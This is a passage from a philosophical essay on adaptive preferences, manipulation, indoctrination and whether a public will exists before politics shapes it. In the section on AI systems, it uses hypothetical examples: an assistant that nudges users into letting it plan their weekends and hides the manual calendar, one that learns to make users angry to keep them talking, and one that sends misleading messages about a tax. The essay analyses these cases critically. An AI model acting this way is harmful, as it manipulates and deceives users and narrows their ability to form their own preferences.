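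Enoch has a harder time explaining the activist. He could compare the activist with the pianist, because injustice put each of them in a situation where he discovered something worth loving. A flood too big for one person to deal with might have taught the activist to value collective work just as well, which suggests that the injustice was incidental. But the fox would also have stopped wanting the grapes if a landslide, rather than Aesop, had put them out of reach. If the activist's preference is autonomous because an innocent cause could have produced it in the same way, the fox's should be too, and Enoch says it is not.

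A better reply is that the activist has made the preference his own. He knows why he joined, remembers disliking the group's methods and has since found reasons to value them. Unlike the hungry woman, he has also lived by a different preference and can compare the two. This reply complicates the theory, though, because whether a preference is a person's own now depends largely on what they do with it after injustice has produced it.

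### A society that creates the wants it satisfies

Pettigrew's other objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. To apply it, we have to know whether a society is unjust. Pettigrew suggests that the answer depends partly on whether people get what they want, not counting wants that are adaptive in the troubling way. But on Enoch's account, whether a want is adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is unjust.

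In a hypothetical society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women become somewhat more altruistic than men, and men somewhat more self-centred, but neither sex goes to extremes. Everyone gets a role that suits the preferences society has given them. If we assume that the society is just, the women's preferences are sound and satisfying them counts in its favour, which supports the assumption. The assumption that the society is unjust supports itself in the same way, because it makes the women's preferences defective, so satisfying them does not count in the society's favour. Pettigrew worries that there might be no fact about which assumption is true, not merely that we would struggle to find out.

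Enoch himself rules out one version of this circle by saying that the injustice cannot consist of the very loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. The injustice can, however, be an earlier attack on the person's autonomy. For example, if a girl's parents locked her in the house to keep her from school, this could help explain why her later preference for housework is not fully her own.

Enoch could extend the same rule to Pettigrew's society. If that society bars women from men's jobs or punishes women who refuse to care for others, it violates their rights whether or not they are content, and we can judge their preferences in that light. If it commits no such injustice, he could accept that their preferences do not have this defect, however well the society satisfies them. This avoids the circularity only if we can identify some injustices without first asking whether people's wants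 are satisfied. People who disagree about rights will also disagree about whose preferences are autonomous. Enoch thinks clear cases of injustice are common enough that we seldom need a complete theory.

### Room and resources

Pettigrew has since proposed his own account in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026). He examines several mechanisms by which unjust social forces can shape preferences, and argues that consent based on the resulting preferences is effective in some cases but not others. He explains the idea for a general audience in an essay of the same name on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

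In one of the essay's examples, you offer a visitor an ornament because you always want other people to have what they want. The preference is real, but you acquired it because your family punished you whenever you sought anything for yourself. In another, you agree to risky surgery that might save your ability to work, because your society's schools, films and politicians all taught you that an unproductive life has no value. Pettigrew thinks your consent is less than fully effective in both cases.

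Pettigrew contrasts these cases with that of Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of social stigma, material penalties and pressure from a partner. While raising the child, Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective. Unjust pressure led to Holt's new preference, but it did so by making Holt attend closely to parenthood.

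Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room and what resources each mechanism leaves people to exercise their own agency. The threat of punishment leaves you little room to decide whether to be so altruistic. A society that teaches only one view of work may leave you room to think, but it withholds resources such as access to other ways of thinking. Forced contact with parenthood leaves Holt more room and more resources. The same explanation applies to the activist, who came to value collective action by taking part in it.

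Attention may not protect agency as well as this suggests, because a person can be free to judge the options she sees but have little means of judging those that others have hidden from her. Holt paid close attention to parenthood but had less chance to discover what might have been good about life without children, and the penalties for childlessness made that life look worse than it had to be.

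Enoch could accept much of Pettigrew's proposal to fill in the fourth condition. Injustice would shape a preference in the appropriate way when it took away the room or resources a person needed to make up her own mind. But Pettigrew still limits his account to pressure that is both social and unjust, and sets aside why it must be both. He too needs some way of identifying injustice, so his proposal deals with his counterexamples better than it deals with the threat of circularity.

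### AI systems that shape the wants they serve

An AI company could resemble Pettigrew's society on a smaller scale. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system might carry out a person's stated aims while narrowing the person's capacity to revise them. Suppose an assistant learns that users who plan their own weekends often cancel their subscriptions. It starts suggesting plans, praising users who accept them and making the manual calendar harder to find. After a year, 80% of users would rather let the assistant decide, and most of them enjoy the weekends it arranges.

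To use Enoch's criterion, a critic has to find an injustice that she could recognise without first deciding whether the users' new preferences are autonomous. She would be arguing in a circle if she said that the company wronged its users by giving them preferences that are not their own, and then cited that wrong as the reason the preferences are not their own. Calling the company's conduct manipulation does not help if she means only that it shaped people's wants wrongfully.

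Deception is the clearest candidate. If the assistant told users that most people regret the weekends they plan themselves, and the company had made this up, the lie would wrong them whatever they came to want. It would also shape their preferences much as the lie about her prospects shaped the young musician's. But suppose the assistant tells this lie to 2 million users, who then convince another million people who have never used it. Enoch's criterion normally requires an injustice to the person who holds the preference, so the critic would have to argue that the company wronged the additional million too. Otherwise she could say only that their preferences rest on a false belief, which Enoch treats as a possible defect of a different kind.

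A company can influence people without lying, so a critic may need to appeal to other rights. In an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026), Sean Aas argues for a right to mental integrity. He thinks some high-pressure selling is wrong even though it involves no independently wrongful deception, coercion or harm, because salespeople create beliefs and desires by overwhelming customers' mental defences. An assistant that waited until users were exhausted and then pressed them to hand over their plans might violate such a right. The critic can determine whether it overwhelmed their defences from what happened at the time, before she judges the resulting preference. Her argument would be circular only if she defined an overwhelmed defence as one that had let in a preference that was not the person's own.

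The breach must also have shaped the preference in the right way. Suppose the company read users' private messages without permission to learn which users might like jazz, then openly played jazz to them, and they came to love it. Reading the messages would be an injustice, but their love of jazz could still be as much their own as the pianist's love of the piano. The same may be true if the company signed users up for a month of planned weekends without asking, and they enjoyed the weekends. On Pettigrew's account, their later agreement to continue could be effective, like Holt's agreement to have a second child, though the company would still have wronged them by signing them up.

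Unequal control is a more natural complaint for a whole public to make. In another abstract for the same conference, Cara Addleman describes "second-order domination", in which some groups have disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form. She compares these groups to a benevolent monarch who stops citizens from dominating each other but still dominates them herself, because she alone has the power to protect them. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar argument about social media: companies with unaccountable power to mould people's thoughts dominate them even when they don't interfere. If it is unjust for anyone to hold so much unaccountable power over others, the critic can establish the injustice without examining people's preferences.

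But the injustice must still have shaped what people want. If a company had the power to change a nation's views on immigration but never used it, that power would have affected nobody's preferences. If the company instead used its dominant position to give everyone accurate information and the best arguments on each side, some people would change their minds, but it would be hard to show that its lack of accountability had made their new views any less their own. In either case, people could reasonably demand control over the company because of the power it holds over them, but they could not cite their own views on immigration as evidence of the harm.

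## What separates teaching and persuading from indoctrination and manipulation?

An AI company could have too much power over what people want and still use it only to inform them. Critics who think a company manipulated people can examine how it influenced them. This seems to avoid the baseline problem, because a critic can object to an assistant's lies whatever the public wanted before. But the critic still has to explain why lying to people, frightening them or flattering them differs from teaching them.

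### Hidden influence

One popular answer is that manipulators hide what they are doing. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. A persuader offers reasons or incentives for the other person to weigh. A coercer leaves someone only one acceptable option, but she knows why she is obeying. A manipulator's target does not know what is influencing her, so she cannot take it into account. Manipulators often exploit a weakness, such as loneliness, and online they can tailor their methods to each person's weaknesses, but the definition does not require them to exploit one.

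Susser and colleagues regard a decision-maker free of all influence as a fiction, and do not compare the target of manipulation with one. They accept the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that even an autonomous person is only part author of her life. She governs herself if she treats her own reasons as authoritative. A hidden influence interferes with this because she acts on someone else's reasons without realising it.

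Their clearest case is a leaked Facebook document that, according to a 2017 report in an Australian newspaper, described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt anxious or useless. Facebook denied offering such targeting. If it had offered it, a girl who saw an advert for make-up an hour after posting about a bad day would have had little reason to suspect the timing.

An influence can be open even if people do not know exactly how it works. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess, without knowing the psychology, that health officials put it there to scare them off smoking. Susser and colleagues imagine that the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. The same pictures would then be manipulative, because an assumption that people can usually rely on would be false.

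This standard has the same ambiguity that Nozick found in coercion. It could refer to the assumptions people actually make (the predictive reading) or the ones they are entitled to make (the moral reading). Adverts that imitate news articles are manipulative because readers assume that an article is not an advert. But if every news site ran such adverts for ten years, readers would stop assuming this, and on the predictive reading the adverts would no longer be manipulative. Susser and colleagues say that people *ought* to be able to assume that nobody is secretly meddling in their decisions, so they seem to need the moral reading.

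Open pressure is harder for Susser and colleagues to account for. Many people would call a teenager manipulative for nagging his mother for a phone, even though he hides neither his aim nor his method. Susser and colleagues disagree. They argue that if the mother cannot resist, her son has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has simply acted on a bad reason. They reach a similar conclusion about Uber's app, which lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Drivers may feel pressured, but they can see what the app is doing. This position is consistent, but it excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

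### Influence that works through mistakes

Noggle has tried to find something that trickery and open pressure have in common, starting with trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. This definition fits Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

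In his book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle extends the idea to pressure, which he thinks is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement. A mother who thinks her son is too young for a phone, but buys one to stop the nagging, makes a mistake, as Othello does. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake.

But people can give in to pressure without making a mistake. Suppose a man threatens to end a friendship unless a woman lends him her car for the day. She values the friendship more than a day's use of the car, so she lends it. He has emotionally blackmailed her, but her choice was sensible. Noggle could reply that the man bargained hard and did not manipulate her, but then Noggle too would be excluding a familiar example of manipulation.

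Noggle also disagrees with Susser and colleagues about hidden influences that improve a decision. Imagine a woman who loves martinis but thinks she should stay sober tonight. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they secretly agree to share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She reads the articles and doesn't drink. Susser and colleagues say that her friends have manipulated her, even though she has made the better decision by her own standards. On Noggle's account, it is hard to see what mistake her friends induced.

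Whether an influence leads someone into a mistake depends on whose ideals we use to identify mistakes. If we use the correct ideals, a critic has to know how much people should fear immigration before she can call a frightening leaflet manipulative. Noggle (1996) uses the influencer's own ideals instead. On his view, a candidate who sincerely thinks immigration is a grave danger doesn't manipulate anyone by handing out the leaflet, but an adviser who privately thinks the danger is trivial does. The critic then doesn't have to decide how much people should fear immigration, but sincere fanatics don't count as manipulators.

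It does not remove the baseline either. Noggle's earlier test, as *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes it, is whether the target's attitudes meet the influencer's ideals less closely than they otherwise would. "Otherwise would" is a counterfactual baseline, though a modest one, since it concerns what one act did to one person's attitudes.

### Indifference and intention

The philosopher Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator's attitude. In his 2022 account, someone manipulates by choosing a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that this can happen openly as well as secretly. He first called the attitude carelessness, but renames it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. One of his examples is a person who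 shares fake news to show which group she belongs to. She is trying neither to deceive anyone nor to show them the truth.

Klenk's account is well suited to AI. Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep users talking, and the assistant learns that they talk longer when it makes them angry about immigration. Nobody at the company planned this. Susser and colleagues could not call it manipulation, because they require someone to have intended the influence to be hidden. On Klenk's account it can count as manipulation, because the training rewarded whatever kept people talking, whether or not it gave them reasons.

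Other philosophers still require intention, but in a weaker form. Marcia Baron thinks someone can manipulate by aiming to get her way while being reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks the gifts are manipulative even if Joan has no conscious wish to cause guilt.

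Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a definition of intent for AI systems that does not require a mind like ours. On the version they describe, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and benefits from it. The angry users' assistant might meet this definition if higher engagement counts as a benefit. A company could then face a charge of manipulation before anyone settles whether its assistant has real intentions.

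The indifference criterion has counterexamples in both directions. A job candidate wears a suit to an interview to make a good impression, though the suit is little evidence of how he will work. He may not care whether it gives the interviewer a reason to hire him, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation. Conversely, a preacher may care deeply about showing his followers reasons and sincerely think that the founder's word is the best reason there is. He is not indifferent, but his followers may still lose the habit of asking questions.

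In a 2016 book, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His 2025 book *Manipulation* opens with an example that fits this definition well. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed. The altered feed gave users nothing to deliberate about, and they did not know Facebook had altered it.

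A careful lie fits Sunstein's definition less well, because a patient who spends a week studying a doctor's invented statistics has reflected a great deal and is still deceived. Susser and colleagues also object to the word "sufficiently" in the definition. Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if appealing so little to the kidnapper's reason was justified, they argue, it is unclear why it was not sufficient.

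According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's 2025 book expresses doubt that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, and proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, which would need only a rough definition. This approach is reasonable for a regulator choosing which sales tactics to ban, but it is less helpful to someone trying to decide whether a lawful influence has corrupted a public's views.

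### Manipulation between friends and lovers

All of these definitions seem to assume that manipulation is a departure from how people normally deal with each other. In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss argued instead that manipulation and deception pervade human life and are often benign or even valuable. Her best-known example is falling in love. People who are courting play down their faults and try to seem a little mysterious, and romance might not survive without this.

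Buss also denied that manipulation usually destroys autonomy. A manipulator normally relies on his target to make a choice, and she makes one. An autonomous person might also accept being open to such influence, since refusing could mean giving up romance. Buss concluded that when manipulating people is wrong, the reason has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy.

Her critics can reply that making a choice is not enough. Someone who invests her savings because of a lie chooses freely in one sense, but she is less able to achieve what she set out to do. They can also say that a form of manipulation people would welcome, such as flirting, is not wrongful. Susser and colleagues add that people care about making up their own minds even when leaving the decision to someone else would give the same or a better result. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his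 flat's furniture himself although a decorator might have done it better.

These replies count against Buss's claim about autonomy, but they concede much of her point about how common manipulation is. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and argues that manipulation has no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, that is present in every case. He thinks people could hardly get along without some manipulation. For example, someone might flatter a nervous guest a little to put them at ease.

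If Buss and Cohen are even partly right, a critic who shows that an AI assistant uses methods philosophers list as manipulative must also explain what is wrong with using them here, because friends and lovers use them too. She might say that people on a date expect some charm and can be charming in return, whereas someone who asks an assistant about tax policy expects an answer.

### Raising a child who cannot consent

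Consent is a simpler test. Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation might occur when an outsider deliberately changes someone's preferences without permission, whether openly or covertly. This test works well for many cases involving adults. For example, a person who signs up for a wine-tasting course has agreed to let someone change her tastes.

But a two-year-old has not agreed to his parents' influence, and he cannot weigh the reasons not to bite his sister. His parents will change what he wants anyway, partly by methods he does not notice. If all of this counted as manipulation, everyone's upbringing would involve manipulation.

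The problem is more basic than consent. If a person's values are her own only when she chose them, then the earlier values she used to choose them must also be her own. Tracing this back leads to a baby with no values to choose by, so it seems that nobody's values are their own. Noggle discussed this puzzle, which is the baseline problem for a single life, in a 2005 essay on what he called the paradox of self-creation.

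The obvious solution is to drop the requirement that people choose their first values. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took this approach in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". In his account, parents respond to a child's temperament and talents, and the child has more say as she grows. Other people and her less developed earlier self both shape her character at each stage, so she can help form it without ever having to create herself from nothing.

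Feinberg argued that children have some rights "in trust", which adults can violate before the child is able to use them. A baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who crippled him would violate his right to do so later. Similarly, an upbringing can close off careers, beliefs and ways of life before the child has had a chance to consider them. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A 14-year-old who left school then would have found it much harder to become an engineer if she later wanted to.

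Critics point out that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day may never be much good at football, but switching to a new hobby every month may leave the child not much good at anything. Growing up inside a religion also gives people something they could not get from briefly trying all of them. Feinberg's defenders can ask for enough options instead of as many as possible, including the knowledge and skills to leave the community, but someone has to decide which options matter and how many are enough.

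None of this excuses shaping adults' wants in the same way. Parents have to shape a toddler's wants because he cannot yet do it himself, but an AI company trying to change an adult's tastes can ask her whether she agrees to it.

### Four tests of indoctrination

A school can leave careers open and still indoctrinate its pupils. Some philosophers of education define indoctrination by its *content*. On this view, it means teaching doctrines, such as political or religious creeds, as though they were established facts. Teaching a class that the Party is always right would therefore be indoctrination, while teaching the periodic table would not. But a teacher can explain Catholic beliefs without trying to convert anyone, and another could teach chemistry so dogmatically that pupils became afraid to question it.

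This suggests looking at method instead. Indoctrinators threaten, repeat slogans and keep rival views out of sight. These methods are a useful warning sign with older pupils, but less useful with small children, because repetition and praise are often the only methods that work with them. Parents teach a toddler not to bite, for example, before the child can understand why.

Ivan Snook, a philosopher of education from New Zealand, proposed a test of *intention* in 1972. A teacher indoctrinates if she intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This test can distinguish two teachers who use the same textbook. It also implies that a government's wish to change students' views, as with China's politics curriculum, is not enough for indoctrination unless the government wants students to hold the new views whatever the evidence. But the test does not count a teacher in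 a dictatorship as indoctrinating if she reads out the official lesson only to keep her job, without intending her pupils to believe it, even though her class could end up as closed-minded as a zealot's.

The remaining test is whether pupils' beliefs stay open to revision. The philosopher Harvey Siegel argues that children have to acquire some beliefs before they can assess reasons, and that this is not indoctrination if their education helps them assess those beliefs later. This is the most promising test for anyone worried about baselines, because it doesn't require comparing pupils with a child nobody has influenced. One can instead ask whether a 20-year-old is able to assess and revise the views her school taught her.

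Even so, beliefs can be too easy to revise. An adult who would stop believing that the Earth is round after watching one video is not better educated than one who would not. And hardly anyone thinks a person has been indoctrinated because no argument would get him to approve of torturing children. Pupils may hold a belief stubbornly because their school closed their minds or because it gave them excellent evidence. Beliefs should be open to good reasons, so applying the test requires a view about which reasons are good.

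### Five cases compared

The table applies the four accounts of manipulation to five invented cases, using Sunstein's 2016 definition.

| Influence | Hidden? (Susser and colleagues) | Works by a mistake? (Noggle) | Indifferent to reasons? (Klenk) | Too little reflection? (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent praises a toddler for sharing until he enjoys it | Yes, if he can't see her aim | No, if sharing is worth enjoying | No, if she wants him to see why it matters | Depends what a toddler is owed |
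| A civics teacher omits criticisms of the constitution that he finds serious | Yes, if pupils assume he is giving both sides | Yes, they become overconfident | Yes, if he cares only that they approve | Partly, since they reflect on half the evidence |
| An advertiser pays a footballer to drink its lemonade in a labelled advert | No | Yes, if his fame is no reason to buy it | Yes, if any popular face would do | Probably |
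| A campaign openly shames its supporters into voting | No | Only if the shame is excessive or they act against their judgement | Yes, if it would use any line that worked | Probably |
| An AI assistant learns to keep users talking by making them angry | Not without someone who intended to hide it | Yes, if the anger is unwarranted | Yes | Probably |

The civics teacher comes closest to failing every test, although his lesson may look the most respectable of the five. He could fix much of the problem by telling pupils that he is giving one side and showing them where to find the other. The parent could not do the same for a toddler, so Feinberg's question about the child's later options suits her better than any of the four.

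Most of these cells have no answer until someone supplies a standard for how people should influence others. That standard is now the baseline, in place of one for what people should want. For the teacher, it is what pupils are entitled to assume about a lesson. For the campaign, it might be how ashamed a person should feel about not voting. Klenk needs a view of how much concern for reasons speakers owe their listeners, and Sunstein needs a view of how much reflection is enough.

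This move makes some disputes easier to settle. People who disagree about a land tax can agree that a company should not invent statistics about it, and investigators can check the company's records for evidence without working out what the public would have wanted otherwise. The move helps less when the standard depends on the disputed issue itself. For example, whether an assistant has made users too angry about immigration depends partly on the disputed effects of immigration.

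Standards for good influence are also endogenous. People whose schools taught them that questioning officials is rude may think officials owe them little explanation, so the fact that most people accept a standard is not enough to justify it.

### From manipulated people to a manipulated public

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a success concept, meaning that, like deception, it occurs only when it works. Someone who lies has not deceived anyone until someone believes her. They therefore concentrate on manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. A critic can establish that a company used such a practice by examining what the company did. To show that the practice shifted a public's preferences, the critic also has to find out how many people it changed.

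Suppose a country has 40 million voters, 10 million of whom use an AI assistant, and the assistant sends 2 million of those users misleading messages in favour of a tax. If 5% of the recipients change their minds, the assistant has won over 100,000 people, or 0.25% of voters. That could decide a close referendum, but it is a small share of the public.

Finding the 5% requires a comparison with what these voters would have thought without the messages, so a claim about a public still needs the counterfactual baseline that the process accounts seemed to avoid. Susser and colleagues hold that a person can be manipulated and still decide as she would have anyway. A company could therefore wrong most people in a country by interfering with their decisions without changing the public's preferences.

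Like Enoch's criterion, these accounts have trouble with people who pick up a lie second-hand. Suppose the 100,000 people convince 300,000 friends. The 100,000 believe what they are saying and want their friends to see the reasons for it, so neither Klenk nor Susser and colleagues would call these conversations manipulative. A critic who wants to count the 300,000 as manipulated has to judge the whole chain of influence, starting with the assistant, and explain why it is still manipulative when the steps in the middle are honest.

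Manipulation may also come from many people with no common plan, as when thousands of advertisers each mislead a few customers in ways that together make a country more materialistic. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from social pressures such as the stereotypes that discourage girls from becoming doctors. Online manipulators, by contrast, target particular individuals, and it is easier to say who benefits. This distinction keeps them from treating a whole culture as a manipulator, but it leaves out AI systems that change millions of people's views in the same direction without anyone having intended it. To call these systems manipulative, a critic could follow Klenk and argue that the developer was indifferent to how its system influenced people.

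An influence on a group can also be hard to detect in any one member. Franklin and colleagues argue that exploiting small psychological differences across a group can be effective, because those differences allow simple predictions of how its members will react. They also warn that a system may change people's preferences long before the change affects their behaviour. A study of only the next election could miss such a change.

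Someone can also manipulate an election without manipulating the public, because the result can change even when voters' preferences don't. The American political scientist William Riker studied politicians who win by rearranging the choices, for instance by redrawing district boundaries or adding an amendment that makes a popular bill unacceptable.

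## Is there a public will before politics shapes it?

In Riker's account, politicians win by rearranging the choices voters face, not by changing voters' preferences. This account assumes that voters already have definite preferences about the issue and belong to groups that want different things. Many political scientists doubt both assumptions, and if they are right, it is even harder to say that anyone has corrupted what a whole public wants.

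A critic of an advert can at least ask what a person wanted before she saw it, but a political group may not exist before the politics that is supposed to serve it. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has argued that older Americans became unusually active in politics largely because of Social Security, the federal pension programme, which gave them more money, more free time and a common stake in what the government did. The country had millions of older people in 1930, but they had no Social Security to defend. Someone who accuses an AI assistant of distorting what pensioners want is therefore using the views of a group that an earlier policy helped to create as the baseline.

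Political theorists who generalise from such cases are called constructivists. As *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains, they hold that people's identities, interests and preferences take shape through being represented, rather than existing ready-made beforehand.

### Two wordings, two majorities

Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, argues that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. A voter may dislike communism and also believe in treating other countries as they treat hers. Both attitudes are real, but they can conflict on the same question, and which one she draws on depends on how someone asks it, which psychologists call a framing effect.

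In 1950, interviewers asked half of a national sample whether the United States should let communist reporters work there, and 36% said yes. They asked the other half first whether Russia should let American reporters in, and 73% of that half then said yes to the communist reporters. Bartels suspects that most observers would trust the 73% more, because those respondents had considered something that people find relevant once someone mentions it. But other considerations are relevant too, and no interviewer could mention them all.

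Rewording a survey question can change people's answers even when the new wording gives them nothing new to consider. In surveys from 1984 to 1986, only 20–25% of Americans said that the government spent too little on "welfare", but 63–65% said that it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". In the 1970s, nearly half of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels can suggest no sensible way to decide which answer in each pair is the public's true opinion.

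People may lack firm views even on an issue they have argued about for decades, such as abortion. In 1996, about 40% of respondents to a national survey said that the law should always let a woman have an abortion as a matter of personal choice. When researchers reinterviewed them a year later, 39% of that group favoured a ban on some late-term abortions.

Wording can also affect a binding vote. In 1997, Houston's city council rewrote a referendum on affirmative action. The original was worded as a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment", which polls suggested voters would approve. The council instead asked voters whether the city should stop using affirmative action in hiring and contracting. Either wording would have had the same legal effect, but voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%.

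If an AI assistant began to say "assistance to the poor" where newspapers had said "welfare", measured support for the spending might rise by as much as 40 points without anyone learning a new fact. The newspapers' wording is no better a guide to what the public really wants than the assistant's, so the rise is a huge distortion only to a critic who takes the newspapers' wording as the baseline.

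Other evidence suggests that public opinion is more stable. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical words. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by six percentage points or more. Larger changes usually made sense given a war, a recession or other news. They suggest that individuals' errors and passing moods cancel out across a large sample.

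A frame, however, pushes people who hear it in the same direction, so averaging their answers does not remove its effect. Because Page and Shapiro compared answers to identical questions, their results are compatible with Bartels's. The "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" figures both barely changed over three years, yet they stayed about 40 points apart. This stability matters to a critic of AI because it means that a sudden large shift in answers to the same question needs an explanation, but she cannot use it to decide which question to ask.

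### The constituency paradox

The political theorist Lisa Disch accepts most of this evidence but thinks that Bartels and others draw the wrong lesson from it. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch 2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence". Researchers expect governments to respond to preferences that citizens form independently, but they find that citizens form coherent preferences with the help of messages that politicians send for their own ends. The researchers conclude that something is wrong with democracy, but Disch thinks their expectation was mistaken.

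Disch (2012) names the underlying problem in the title of *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*. Officials claim only to stand for their constituents' interests, but representing people helps create those interests. We therefore cannot judge a representative by whether she did what her constituency already wanted, because she may have helped create both the constituency and its wants.

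In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Disch traces the paradox to two reasonable hopes. People want to control their representatives, since otherwise voting would be pointless. They also want representatives to be creative, since a government that only carried out people's present wishes would never show them a possibility they had missed. She gives the example of leaded petrol. Americans in the 1970s did not worry about it day to day, but others worried on their behalf and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel.

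Americans had always wanted healthy children, so the campaign served a want they already had. This suggests that prior wants can matter. But wanting healthy children does not determine how much to pay for petrol, and the makers of leaded fuel could have appealed to the same parents' wish for cheap driving.

Elster's *The Market and the Forum* contrasts shopping with voting. A shop can take its customers' wants as given because what each customer buys mainly affects that customer. A vote also affects other people, who can reasonably object if it came from spite or adaptation to limited options. Elster is therefore sympathetic to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that politics should change preferences through public discussion, not just add them up. People in a public debate can hardly argue for a policy by saying it will make them rich, so they have to appeal to the common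 good, and over time they may come to care about it.

Elster warns that if people adopt the views they have been voicing just to escape the discomfort of insincerity, their new preferences are no more autonomous than the fox's. But if he and Habermas are even roughly right, a public that left a long debate with exactly the preferences it brought would have gained little from it. A baseline that treats every departure from those original preferences as damage would count a successful debate as harmful.

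### Enlightened preference

A natural alternative is to compare the public's actual preferences with its enlightened or "true" ones, which Page and Shapiro define as those people would hold with full and accurate information. By this standard, leaders who steer people away from their true preferences are manipulating the public, and a government that then does what the public asks is not democratic in any worthwhile sense.

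Page and Shapiro concede that nobody can know what people would prefer with full information, since nobody has it. But they think we can still infer that people have departed from those preferences when they rely on systematically false or misleading information. If a government invents an attack to win support for a war, an informed public would probably have supported the war less, even if no one can say exactly how much less. This test is practical, and it gives no special authority to what people thought before the lie.

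It also shifts attention from voters' supposed stupidity to the people who inform them. Page and Shapiro found that the statements of experts and commentators in the news were associated with especially large changes in public opinion, and they ask who trains, funds and selects these experts. Their later book, *The Rational Public*, defends the soundness of collective opinion but also documents some alarming cases of manipulation.

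The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gives enlightened preferences a more central role. She points out that politicians often try to please voters at the next election rather than keep the promises they made at the last one. A senator with a six-year term has time to change what voters want before they judge her. Mansbridge thinks this can be democratic if the senator educates voters instead of manipulating them. Education, in her sense, uses arguments on the merits and serves people's interests, which she understands as their enlightened preferences, reflecting experience and emotional understanding as well as facts.

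Disch objects that people disagree about what their interests are, and that much of politics is about this disagreement. A politician who says that a carbon tax is in drivers' real interests has taken a side in the dispute, so we cannot use her claim to decide whether she educated or manipulated the drivers who came to agree with her. Page and Shapiro ran into this problem themselves. They suspected American news of favouring capitalism and official foreign policy, but mention that another political scientist, Aaron Wildavsky, had written to them about quite different possible biases.

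Her other objection is that democracy needs persuasion, including kinds that don't resemble reasoned discussion. Large numbers of people rarely organise themselves, and she thinks those who do are most likely to be wealthy people who feel that their property is under threat. Everyone else needs leaders to offer slogans, identify opponents and convince them that a fight is worth joining. If leaders had to wait for a constituency to form by itself, the rich would face less opposition.

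*Constituency Deliberation* goes further and argues that it is empirically impossible to tell legitimate education from illegitimate manipulation. This seems too strong. A doctor or a minister who makes up statistics is not educating anyone, and an investigator can often prove that the statistics are false. But checking facts can't settle whether to ask people about "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Even a public with full information about government spending might answer the two questions differently.

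### Conflicts brought out and conflicts suppressed

Disch proposes to judge an act of representation by how it affects political conflict, including which disputes and groups it brings out and which it suppresses. She also considers whether the process is "reflexive", meaning that it stays open to challenge, above all from the people whom representatives claim to speak for. She draws on the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that every political organisation brings some conflicts into politics and keeps others out.

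Disch applies the test to Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement with the slogan "We are the 99%". She notes that most of the protesters were not among the poorest 99% of the world, but she thinks the slogan worked because it turned inequality into a conflict that Americans could join. Her main criticism of the American political system follows the same reasoning. Officials listen more to the rich, which is bad enough, but in her view the system also helps wealthy interests to form and discourages Americans who want less inequality from organising.

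A critic probably cannot condemn anything with this test alone, because every slogan suppresses some conflicts. "We are the 99%" puts a well-paid surgeon on the same side as the woman who cleans her office, and hides any quarrel between them about wages. The critic also has to say which hidden conflicts matter. When Disch complains on behalf of Americans who want less inequality, she seems to rely on a desire they had before anyone mobilised them.

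Disch's clearest example of manipulation also relies on familiar standards, a rule against deception and a counterfactual baseline. On her account of the run-up to the Iraq war, American and British leaders agreed to invade and then staged a search for weapons to make the decision look legitimate. Disch thinks this was worse than an ordinary lie because it was a whole production that got people to agree to a war they might not otherwise have thought worth the money or the lives.

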